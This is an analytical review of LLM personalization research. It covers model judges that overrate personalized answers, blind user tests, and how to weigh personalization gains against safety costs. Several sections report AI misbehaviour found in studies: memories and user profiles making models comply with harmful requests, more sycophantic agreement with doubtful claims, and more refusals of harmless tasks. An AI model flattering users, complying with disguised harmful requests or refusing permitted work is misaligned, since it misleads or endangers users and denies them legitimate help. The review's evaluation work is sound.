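*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* compares people and models at three steps of personalization. A model extracts traits from a user's chat history, decides which traits matter for a new prompt, and writes a response that uses them. The histories came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and three paid annotators judged the results of each step.

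The first step went wrong more often with real conversations than with synthetic ones. The annotators doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the traits that came from real conversations. Over half of all doubtful traits were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another 16% confused the task with the user, as when the model read a fictional cover letter and recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience.

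For the second step, the annotators and five language models judged whether a trait was relevant to a prompt for nearly 4,000 pairs. Each annotator marked about 20% of the traits as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60%. In one example, an untrained small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

The instructions, which were to answer yes if the trait would change the response in any way, including its tone or choice of examples, may account for part of this gap. That wording covers a lot if taken literally, and the models may have taken it more literally than the annotators did. But the annotators could also see the models' votes, which probably moved their answers closer to the models'. The gap could have been wider if the votes had been hidden.

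Agreement among several model judges would not have revealed the problem. Kappa was 0.60 among the models and 0.43 among the people, but only 0.30 between models and people. A panel of five such judges would look reliable while rewarding responses for using traits that people consider irrelevant.

### Personalized responses compared with generic ones

In the third step, the same five models wrote responses using only the traits that most annotators had marked as relevant, which should have favored personalization. The annotators saw each personalized response beside a generic one, in random order. For each relevant trait, they rated which response they preferred given that trait, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). The 80 pairs of responses gave 367 combinations of a pair and a trait, and three annotators rated each combination, for a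 total of 1,101 ratings.

Annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. The paper does not separate ties from losses in this figure. If all were losses, the personalized responses would have a win rate of 45%. If all were ties and counted as half wins, it would be 73%. The average rating was 3.18, where 3 is neutral, so the annotators slightly favored the personalized responses.

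The same models also acted as judges, and all of them rated the personalized responses more highly than people did.

| Judge | Average rating | Gain over neutral | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.18 | 0.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
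| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 1.02 | 0.38 |

The paper treats the low correlations as evidence that model judges are unreliable substitutes for people. But the annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. A fourth annotator of the same kind would correlate with the average of the first three at about

√3 × 0.325 / √(1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.44.

The best judge, at 0.38, therefore ranked responses almost as well as another person would have. Gemma and Qwen did clearly worse.

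The overscoring is stronger evidence against the judges, because random disagreement would not push all five in the same direction. Measured from the neutral point, the judges' scores showed a gain two to six times as large as people's ratings did. Llama's scores correlated best with people's ratings but were also by far the most inflated, so a good correlation does not rule out inflation. Constant overscoring would cancel out when the same judge scored two personalization methods, but not when a personalized response was compared with a generic one.

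The size of the inflation is uncertain. With only eighty pairs, the smallest gap between a judge and the annotators, 0.23 points, could partly be due to chance. Three other annotators might also be more generous. More importantly, the annotators were not the users. They judged each response as if the extracted traits were true, although many were doubtful. A user whose profile wrongly listed five years in marketing could have liked the personalized response less than the annotators did. Another user might have appreciated details whose value a stranger could not see.

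### Explicit mentions of user traits

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* suggests that judges overrate responses that visibly use the profile, such as one that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" and is otherwise generic. This fits the experiment in which a model had no user data but was told to write as if it knew the user, and its responses received high personalization ratings. To test the idea, the paper compares each judge's ratings of responses that explicitly mentioned a trait with its ratings of responses that did not.

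Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to explicit mentions. People rated them only 0.03 points higher, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower. A preference for explicit mentions therefore does not fully explain why judges overscore personalized responses, because GPT-5.4 and Claude did so without that preference. On average, these annotators did not mind explicit mentions, although the paper describes them as potentially robotic or intrusive.

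The paper also found that models that mentioned traits more often in their own responses tended to reward mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 8% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. Claude mentioned traits in only 5% of its responses, so its penalty for mentions could also reflect a preference for text like its own. Adding the same opening phrase to otherwise identical responses would separate the effect of the mention from other differences between the models' writing.

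### Why another benchmark found 97.5% agreement

*Personalized RewardBench* reports much higher agreement than the previous study. Its model judge and human annotators preferred the same response, or both called a tie, in 2,758 of 2,830 pairs (97.5%). They preferred opposite responses in nine. The difference between the studies comes mainly from how the benchmark produced its pairs and what its annotators were asked to judge.

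The questions came from LaMP-QA, a collection of questions that people posted with a longer account of their situation. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes LaMP-QA's rubrics as lists of key points extracted from that account. *Personalized RewardBench* gave Gemini 3 Flash the question, the user's earlier posts and the rubric, and told it to write one response that covered the listed points and another that avoided them, each at most 100 words long.

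In one case, a doctoral student who had lost interest in their research asked whether to tell their supervisor. One response followed the rubric, which included communicating with the supervisor, and recommended an open conversation about changing direction. The other discussed which topics the student should pursue and hardly mentioned the supervisor. Even a reader who knows nothing about the student can see that only the first response answers the question.

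The annotators and the judge, Qwen2.5-32B, both received the rubric and rated how well each response covered it, which is mostly a test of reading comprehension. The annotators gave the intended responses an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the others less than 1.5. They preferred the intended response in all but three pairs, so a rule that always chose it would have agreed with them 99.9% of the time. People had already marked unsatisfactory responses for rewriting, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. This is a sensible way to make a clean benchmark, but it removes some of the ambiguous cases in which a judge would be most likely to disagree with people.

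Even on these pairs, where the judge almost always agreed with people about which response was better, it measured only about half the gain. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings averaged 0.97 for one kind of response and 0.12 for the other, a difference of 0.85. The judge's ratings averaged 0.86 and 0.39, a difference of 0.47. Its difference was smaller largely because it gave partial credit to responses that people considered failures.

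According to the paper, the two responses differ only in how well they meet personal needs. But its own ratings also show smaller differences in general quality, with the rejected responses scoring 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. This helps explain how the best model did far better than chance with no information about the user.

Both results can hold because the judging tasks differ. A model judge can reliably check whether a short text covers a list of points. Whether a reference to someone's hobby improves an answer is a matter of taste, and people disagree about it too. A researcher who knows what a user wanted from a particular answer can reasonably use a judge to check for it, but the 97.5% figure does not justify using the same judge to rate how well a response suits a general profile.

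### Blind ratings by the users themselves

Studies with real end users are rare. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 personalization papers from a major 2025 language-technology conference and found such studies in only two.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues ran a large blind test for *PRISM-X* (2026), inviting PRISM's participants back two years after they had rated chatbot answers. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. The researchers had used the original ratings to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B into a population-tuned baseline and a personalized model, which reads ten vectors learned for each participant before it reads the prompt. Participants compared these two with the original model and with a model that had a description of the participant in its prompt.

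Each participant held four sets of conversations, on topics such as personal values and emotional wellbeing, and talked to all four models side by side without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each model's first response was the favorite, and how participants rated the whole conversation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Favorite first response | Rating compared with original model |
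|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Population-tuned baseline | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personal description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personalized fine-tuning beat population tuning by only 1.46 points, so population tuning achieved about three-quarters of the personalized model's gain over the original model. If the other two models did not affect the choice, participants would have preferred the personalized first response to the population-tuned one about 53% of the time. That difference was borderline statistically significant, and the difference in first-place rankings after the full conversations was not significant.

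The 1.46 points may not all be user-specific gain. The two fine-tuned models had different training objectives, and none of the four models used another participant's vectors. Comparing the personalized model's results using a participant's own vectors with its results using the generic vectors it has for unknown users would have required no further training. But the test could also understate what personalization can do, because the base model was small and most people had supplied few ratings. Changing tastes are a less likely reason, because 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

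The poor results for the personal descriptions are not enough to conclude that prompting fails in general. The responses prompted with those descriptions were the shortest, and much of their disadvantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The models were also far weaker than those in leading products, where prompts may work better.

Length helped the fine-tuned models too. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original model, and each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length caused this, the extra 49 characters would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25, a large part of the personalized model's 1.46. The personalized model still had a significant advantage over the original after adjusting for length. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of individual benefit, but testing that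 claim requires comparing the personalized model with the population-tuned one.

Fine-tuning also made the models more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree) and more likely to act like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits, even when the conversations were equally long. A blind test with real users prevents a model judge's biases from inflating the gain, but users can still give high ratings to behavior that is bad for them.

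### Simulated versions of the same users

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, using their demographics, values and stated preferences. When GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations, it picked the participant's favorite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it held its own conversations, it did so 32% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favorite 69% of the time.

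Agreement was much better when scores were averaged over all participants. The simulated users' scores for the four models then correlated with the real ones at 0.98 or higher, but such a correlation is easy to reach with only four models, two of them clearly behind. The simulated users who read the real conversations scored the population-tuned model above the personalized one, while real participants did the opposite, and this is the comparison that matters for a user-specific gain. GPT-4o also had a strong position bias. In its own conversations, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position 7% of the time, while real participants chose each position close to 25% of the time.

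### Complaints that judges did not predict

Balepur and colleagues studied a research assistant that builds a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In an automatic test with synthetic users, judges that read the profile preferred personalized suggestions to generic ones in 91 to 95% of comparisons. In a pilot study, five real users liked each kind roughly 60% of the time. The two measures are not identical and five people is a very small sample, but one would expect this contrast if the judges mainly checked whether the suggestions matched the profile.

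In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the assistant for 90 minutes and were satisfied with 73% of its profile statements, suggestions and tailored report passages. The 73% does not measure a personalization gain, because participants knew the output was personalized and did not compare it with a generic version. They complained, for example, that profiles exaggerated their expertise and that tailored suggestions narrowed the report too much or drifted away from the question. The earlier automatic tests had not detected any of the nine most common problems.

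Balepur and colleagues then gave four model judges definitions of each problem and six examples, and asked them to predict which outputs the users had disliked. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and no judge did significantly better. The test was deliberately difficult, since one of the two liked outputs was the closest in style to the disliked one. The judges may therefore have had some skill, but too little to replace the interviews.

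### Novelty and later benefit

Most tests record a user's reaction during a single session, and reactions can change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the chatbot behaved like a companion. In the first session, people rated the companionable versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

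A personalized chatbot could benefit from novelty in the same way as a companionable one, although companionable behavior is not personalization. The experiment also tested one form of personalization directly, by randomly giving some chatbots access to the user's earlier conversations. Averaged over the month, this access had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbots.

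*Tailored to you* (2026) also followed people over several sessions and compared chatbots personalized through memory or a survey with a non-personalized control. Neither kind of personalization changed how appropriate or competent people found the chatbot, with estimated differences of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Ratings of competence rose over time in all three groups, so without the control group, the researchers could have mistaken this rise for a benefit of personalization.

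Satisfaction results also depend on whose ratings a study keeps. In *MemUse* (2026), 40 people wrote to a diary chatbot that was given a random amount of memory for each session. The analysis of satisfaction left out nine people because they had given nearly the same rating every time. Such ratings contain little information about which amount of memory works best, but if those people really were indifferent to the chatbot's memory, leaving them out would overstate the average benefit.

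What people like can also differ from what helps them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found that four weeks of using the chatbots had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, although people became more attached to the companionable ones. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) measured usefulness more directly by having 126 people answer multi-step questions using plans written by language models. The participants also compared the plans, but their preferences did not accurately predict which plans led to correct answers. Individual taste did not explain the mismatch, because people were about as successful with plans they preferred as with plans they did not. On tasks like these, people could prefer a personalized model in most comparisons without reaching more correct answers with it.

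## How errors in the gain change the estimated safety cost

A developer who knows how much users gain from personalization still has to weigh that against any loss of safety. One way to compare the two is the safety cost per point of gain:

cost per point = (baseline's safety score − personalized model's safety score) / (personalized model's score on the gain metric − baseline's score on it).

The safety cost is divided by the personalization gain, so an error in the gain changes the ratio even if the safety test is perfect.

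### Both differences need the same baseline

Suppose a developer tests three models on held-out preference accuracy and on a safety test, both scored from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 60 | 95 |
| Population-tuned | 67 | 92 |
| Personalized | 70 | 91 |

Compared with the unadapted model, the personalized model gains 10 points of accuracy and loses 4 points of safety, a loss of 0.40 safety points per point of accuracy gained. Compared with the population-tuned model, it gains 3 points and loses 1, a loss of 0.33 per point. Both ratios are correct, but the first applies to replacing the original model and the second to replacing one shared model with a personal one.

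Dividing the whole four-point safety loss by the three-point user-specific gain gives 1.33, four times the correct ratio of 0.33, because three of the four safety points were lost during training on pooled preferences, before the model was adapted to individual users. The opposite error, dividing the one-point loss from personal adaptation by the ten-point gain, gives 0.10.

### The direction of each error

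The next table starts from the comparison with the unadapted model and changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Gain | Safety cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Lenient judge doubles the gain | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Users flip 15% of their choices | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Safety test mislabels 10% of responses | 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |

A judge that overrates personalized responses lowers the estimated safety cost per point of gain. The model judges discussed in the previous section measured gains two to six times as large as human raters did, which would divide the estimated cost per point by the same factor. Inconsistent choices raise the estimate, because they shrink the measured gain and leave the measured loss of safety unchanged. A study with simulated users and a lenient judge will therefore tend to report a lower cost per point than a study with real people's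 choices, even if the two models are equally safe.

Random errors in the safety test also make the loss of safety from personalization look smaller. If the test wrongly labels 10% of safe responses as unsafe and 10% of unsafe ones as safe, scores of 95 and 91 become 86 and 82.8, so the measured drop shrinks from 4 points to 3.2. These errors might cancel out the effect of flipped choices by chance, but that can't be relied on.

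### When the gain is close to zero

Even without systematic error, the ratio becomes unreliable when the gain is small. Suppose the safety cost is known to be exactly 1 point, and the gain is 3 points with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.06 to 5.94, so the cost per point could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 17. With a standard error of 1.6, the interval for the gain includes zero, and any ratio above about 0.16 or below about −7 is plausible.

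Health economists have the same problem when they divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* explains that intervals for this ratio can be unbounded or split in two when the extra benefit is near zero, and recommends looking at the joint distribution of the differences in cost and benefit instead.

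The sign of the ratio can also mislead. *Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* points out that a negative ratio could mean either a saving or a loss of benefit. A positive ratio is ambiguous too. If a user profile makes a model 2 points safer and 5 points less useful, the ratio is −2 / −5 = 0.40. The worked example gives the same ratio, although the model there became less safe and more accurate.

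Giving a model information about the user can make it refuse more harmless tasks as well as more harmful ones. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) gave models tasks to carry out, with or without a short biography of the user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of harmless tasks without the biography, 38.1% with it and 46.0% when the biography also disclosed a mental health condition. Most of the models tested also refused more of the harmful tasks when they had user information.

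It is safer to report the gain and the safety cost separately, each with an interval. A developer who needs a single number can use the net benefit, which *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recommends as an alternative without the ratio's statistical problems. Applied to personalization, it is

net benefit = v × gain − safety cost,

where v is the number of safety points the developer would give up for one point of gain. With v = 0.5, the example above has a net benefit of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, with an interval from about −1 to 2. The data cannot settle whether this developer should personalize, and the interval makes that obvious. The choice of v is a value judgment, however, and a fixed v treats all safety points alike. A fall from 99 to 98 doubles the number of unsafe responses, while a fall from 60 to 59 hardly changes it.

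### Safeguards that remove only the personal part

Developers often add a safeguard to a personalized model and report how much of the gain it keeps. Suppose the unadapted model has an accuracy of 60, the population-tuned model 67, and the personalized model 70. If a safeguard lowers the personalized model's accuracy to 67, it removes the entire accuracy gain from adapting to the individual user, and the developer could get the same accuracy from the population-tuned model without storing any personal data. But if the gain is measured against the unadapted model, it falls only from 10 points to 7, so the safeguard appears to keep 70% of the benefit.

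*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) recommends that tests of safeguards for an agent's memory measure both safety and how much of the value of personalization remains. The second measurement means little unless it is a gain over a population-tuned model, with a wrong-user control.

### Harmful compliance counted as a gain

The same change in behavior can also count as both a gain and a safety cost. Suppose that 5% of the test pairs contain a harmful request, with one response that refuses and one that complies, and that users chose the compliant response in 80% of them. The population-tuned model always predicts the refusal, so it is right on 20% of these pairs. The personalized model has learned to predict compliance and is right on 80%. This adds 0.05 × 60 = 3 points to its overall accuracy, which is the whole user-specific gain in the worked example. A chatbot trained on the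 personalized reward model would be less safe, but the metric would count the change as a gain.

Users tend to vote against refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, summarizes the result as a fall in win rate from 36% to 8% when a response refused on ethical grounds, and notes that the analysis made no causal adjustment. Some of the refused requests were probably harmless, and voters would have had good reason to object to those refusals.

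But people's ratings seem to depend little on whether the request was harmless. In a user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the chatbot responded explained 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, and the user's intent explained 0.04%. Direct refusals received the worst ratings.

Metrics based on continued use have a similar problem. Kireyev compared nearly identical risky prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

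A model judge can err in the opposite direction. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), model judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users did. If personalization makes a model refuse less often, users' ratings could show a large gain and a model judge's ratings a small one for the same responses. As a simple precaution, evaluators can remove harmful requests from the gain test and report them only under safety.

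Excessive agreement is harder to separate out, because it can appear in any conversation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses in three preference datasets were. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment participants chose it 2.3 points less often. A model that learned to flatter could therefore show a gain on Chatbot Arena and none on Community Alignment.

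Bhattacharjee and colleagues also measured how user information affects sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw a model into agreeing with a doubtful claim, and sent them to 14 models. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Earlier conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different persona, while long text with no personal content slightly lowered it. The conversations from a different persona work like a wrong-user control for safety, and they suggest that part of the safety cost comes from having any personal context in the prompt. The study did not measure whether users benefited, so this safety cost cannot be compared with a gain.

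### The personalization tax

Dong and colleagues measured the gain and the safety cost with the same reward models. They took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on the choices of individual users, and tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. For dangerous requests, the better response is a refusal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes this rule in its grading instructions for a multilingual version of the test. The table also includes the pooled model.

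| Dataset | Reward model | Preference accuracy | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Original | 62% | 92% | 84% |
| PersonalLLM | Pooled | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| PersonalLLM | Individual | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| P-SOUPS | Original | 51% | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | Pooled | 49% | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | Individual | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Original | 65% | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Pooled | 63% | 87% | 83% |
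| Reddit TL;DR | Individual | 65% | 93% | 84% |

Compared with the original model, the individual models gained 15 points of accuracy on both simulated datasets. They lost 4 points of safety on PersonalLLM and 10 on P-SOUPS, or 0.27 and 0.67 points of safety per point of accuracy gained. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people's choices, accuracy did not change and safety rose by one point, so this ratio is undefined.

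When the pooled model is the baseline, the safety cost changes sign, so this table does not show that personalization reduces safety. The individual models were 5 points safer than the pooled model on PersonalLLM, 12 on P-SOUPS and 6 on TL;DR, and they were also more accurate on all three. The table shows instead that further fine-tuning reduced safety, and that training on pooled choices reduced it more than training on one person's choices did.

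One possible reason is that the pooled choices on P-SOUPS contradict one another, so a pooled model can learn little from them and may lose some of its earlier abilities. The preferences in that dataset concern expertise, level of detail and style, not whether to help with dangerous requests. The loss of safety is therefore more likely to come from forgetting than from a learned preference for harmful answers, and another user's model would probably show it too.

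However, developers deciding whether to personalize sometimes need to compare against the original model rather than the pooled one. On P-SOUPS and TL;DR, the pooled model was both less accurate and less safe than the original, so no developer would choose it. On P-SOUPS, personalizing instead of keeping the original model does lose 10 points of safety.

The headline decline of up to 20% also needs careful interpretation, because the individual models in the table lost at most 10 points of safety and 7 of reasoning. Only the pooled model and the model that received a user ID with each prompt lost 20 points or more, both on P-SOUPS. The model with user IDs still predicted choices no better than chance, so it had no gain to justify the loss.

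The gain and safety loss in this study are easy to mismatch because its main accuracy comparison used a different base model from the safety test. In that comparison, individual models reached 80% on P-SOUPS, a gain of 29 points. Dividing the 10-point safety loss by that gain would give 0.34 points of safety lost per point gained, half of the 0.67 obtained when both figures come from the same models.

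The large gains come from simulated users with strong and perfectly consistent tastes. If real users gained only about one point, as in the matched comparisons on PRISM, and the safety loss stayed at 10 points, each point of gain would come with a loss of 10 points of safety. But the loss might also be smaller with real users, as it was on TL;DR. All of these scores are for reward models, so they don't measure how often a chatbot steered by one would answer a dangerous request.

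### Side effects of style instructions

Spohn and colleagues tested whole language models on their random-mapping benchmark. Besides the gain in style ratings, they measured accuracy on three standard tests. BBQ checks for social bias, here about age, TruthfulQA checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU-Pro covers knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the changes for Qwen-3.5-27B relative to the same model without personalization, with changes in accuracy given in percentage points.

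| Method | Gain in style rating | BBQ | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | BBQ points lost per point of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, with examples | +0.22 | −4.6 | −4.2 | −0.3 | 21 |
| Retrieval, with summaries | +0.26 | −7.2 | −6.4 | −2.3 | 28 |
| Routing | +1.11 | −14.1 | −10.5 | −4.5 | 13 |
| Oracle | +1.93 | −8.2 | −6.2 | −2.5 | 4 |

None of these tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. BBQ comes closest to measuring safety, because it concerns fairness. TruthfulQA could count as a safety measure under a broad definition, but Spohn and colleagues treat it as a test of general capability, like MMLU-Pro. The 14.1-point fall on BBQ is a fall in accuracy, so it doesn't by itself show that the additional errors followed stereotypes about age. The two language models in the study also have exactly the same BBQ accuracy before personalization (92.9%), which is odd because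 one is more than three times the size of the other.

Routing had the largest side effects, but they were smaller per point of gain than retrieval's because routing's gain was much larger. With the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval with examples gained 0.01 and lost 4.9 points on BBQ. The ratio is 490 because the method produced almost no gain.

The random mapping ensures that the gain is specific to the user, but not that the side effects are. An instruction such as "be persuasive" could lower BBQ accuracy regardless of who receives the answer. Giving each user the style instruction meant for another would show how much of the drop comes from the instruction alone. The oracle also gives each user one style instruction, yet it lost far less than routing on all three tests, which suggests that the choice of instructions matters. If the benchmark's judge rates the intended styles more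 generously than readers would, the true safety cost per point of gain is higher than estimated.

An average over users can also hide a safety cost. *PERSONA* (2026) steered the personality of Qwen2.5-7B without adapting it to individual users. Making the model more inventive raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded by 4.5 points, and making it more consistent lowered that share by 4.8 points. If half the users preferred each style, the average safety cost would be about zero, even though half would have a less safe model.

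### Memory and harmful requests

The same question applies to assistants that remember earlier conversations. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five language models harmless memories of a user's life and then asked them harmful questions. They found that a memory can make a dangerous request look innocent. In one example, a user's interest in hiking led an assistant to treat a malicious question about fire as one about campfires. An automatic detector counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request and gave usable details. The table compares each model without memory and with five memory systems.

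| Language model | Harmful responses without memory | With memory (lowest to highest system) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

The paper reports these increases as 15.8% to 243.7% relative to the model without memory. Relative figures exaggerate differences between models that start from different levels. GPT-4o's largest increase was 14.8 points, or 102%, while Qwen3-8B's was 13.6 points, or 158%. The baseline is well chosen because it used the same prompt template and left out only the user's information.

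The evidence for the safety cost is convincing, but Guo and colleagues do not report a gain to compare it with. They measure the usefulness of personalization with LoCoMo, a test of how well an assistant answers questions about past conversations, scored by word overlap with a reference answer. They give no LoCoMo score for the model without memory, which is needed to calculate how much of the gain their safeguard preserves. The safeguard looks for memories that could excuse a harmful request and reminds the model not to use them that way. With GPT-4o mini and a memory system called A-Mem, it lowered the LoCoMo score from 30.0 to 24.4, or 81% of the original score. If the model would have scored 10 without memory, the safeguard kept only 72% of the gain. With two other memory systems, the score changed by less than a point.

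The safeguard also reduced the rate of harmful responses with those two systems to about 19.5%, below the 23.1% of the model without memory, so the reminder may make the model more cautious in general. Adding a similar reminder to the model without memory would give a fairer baseline, and testing with harmless requests would show whether the caution leads to unnecessary refusals.

LoCoMo also measures whether an assistant remembers, not whether its user is better off. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred answers that drew on their past conversations in 43.3% of comparisons when the model was instructed to use memory cautiously. They preferred answers without memory only slightly less often, and the rest were ties. The share preferring answers with memory fell to 38.7% with ordinary instructions and 34.6% with instructions to personalize aggressively. If the assistants tested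 by Guo and colleagues helped their users as little, the safety cost per point of gain would be very high or meaningless, whatever their LoCoMo scores.

*OP-Bench* (2026) has the same limitation on the gain side. It found that memory lowered scores by 26 to 61% on a test for irrelevant, sycophantic and repetitive responses, and that attempts to fix this often lowered LoCoMo performance. Of the three faults, only sycophancy is plausibly a safety problem, so the drop in the combined score overstates how much memory reduces safety.

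Other studies use similar words for different quantities. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs* (2025) compares models' safety and utility when they are told the user's identity, but it measures utility as performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. *CASTLE* (2026) defines "personalization gain" as the ratio of a model's safety score with a student's profile to its score without one. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* reports that information about the user raised safety scores by 43.2% across six models, in sensitive situations where the right answer depends on the person's circumstances. Such safety improvements belong in the numerator of the cost per point, as a negative safety cost. A profile could improve these answers and still make the model more likely to help with a harmful request.
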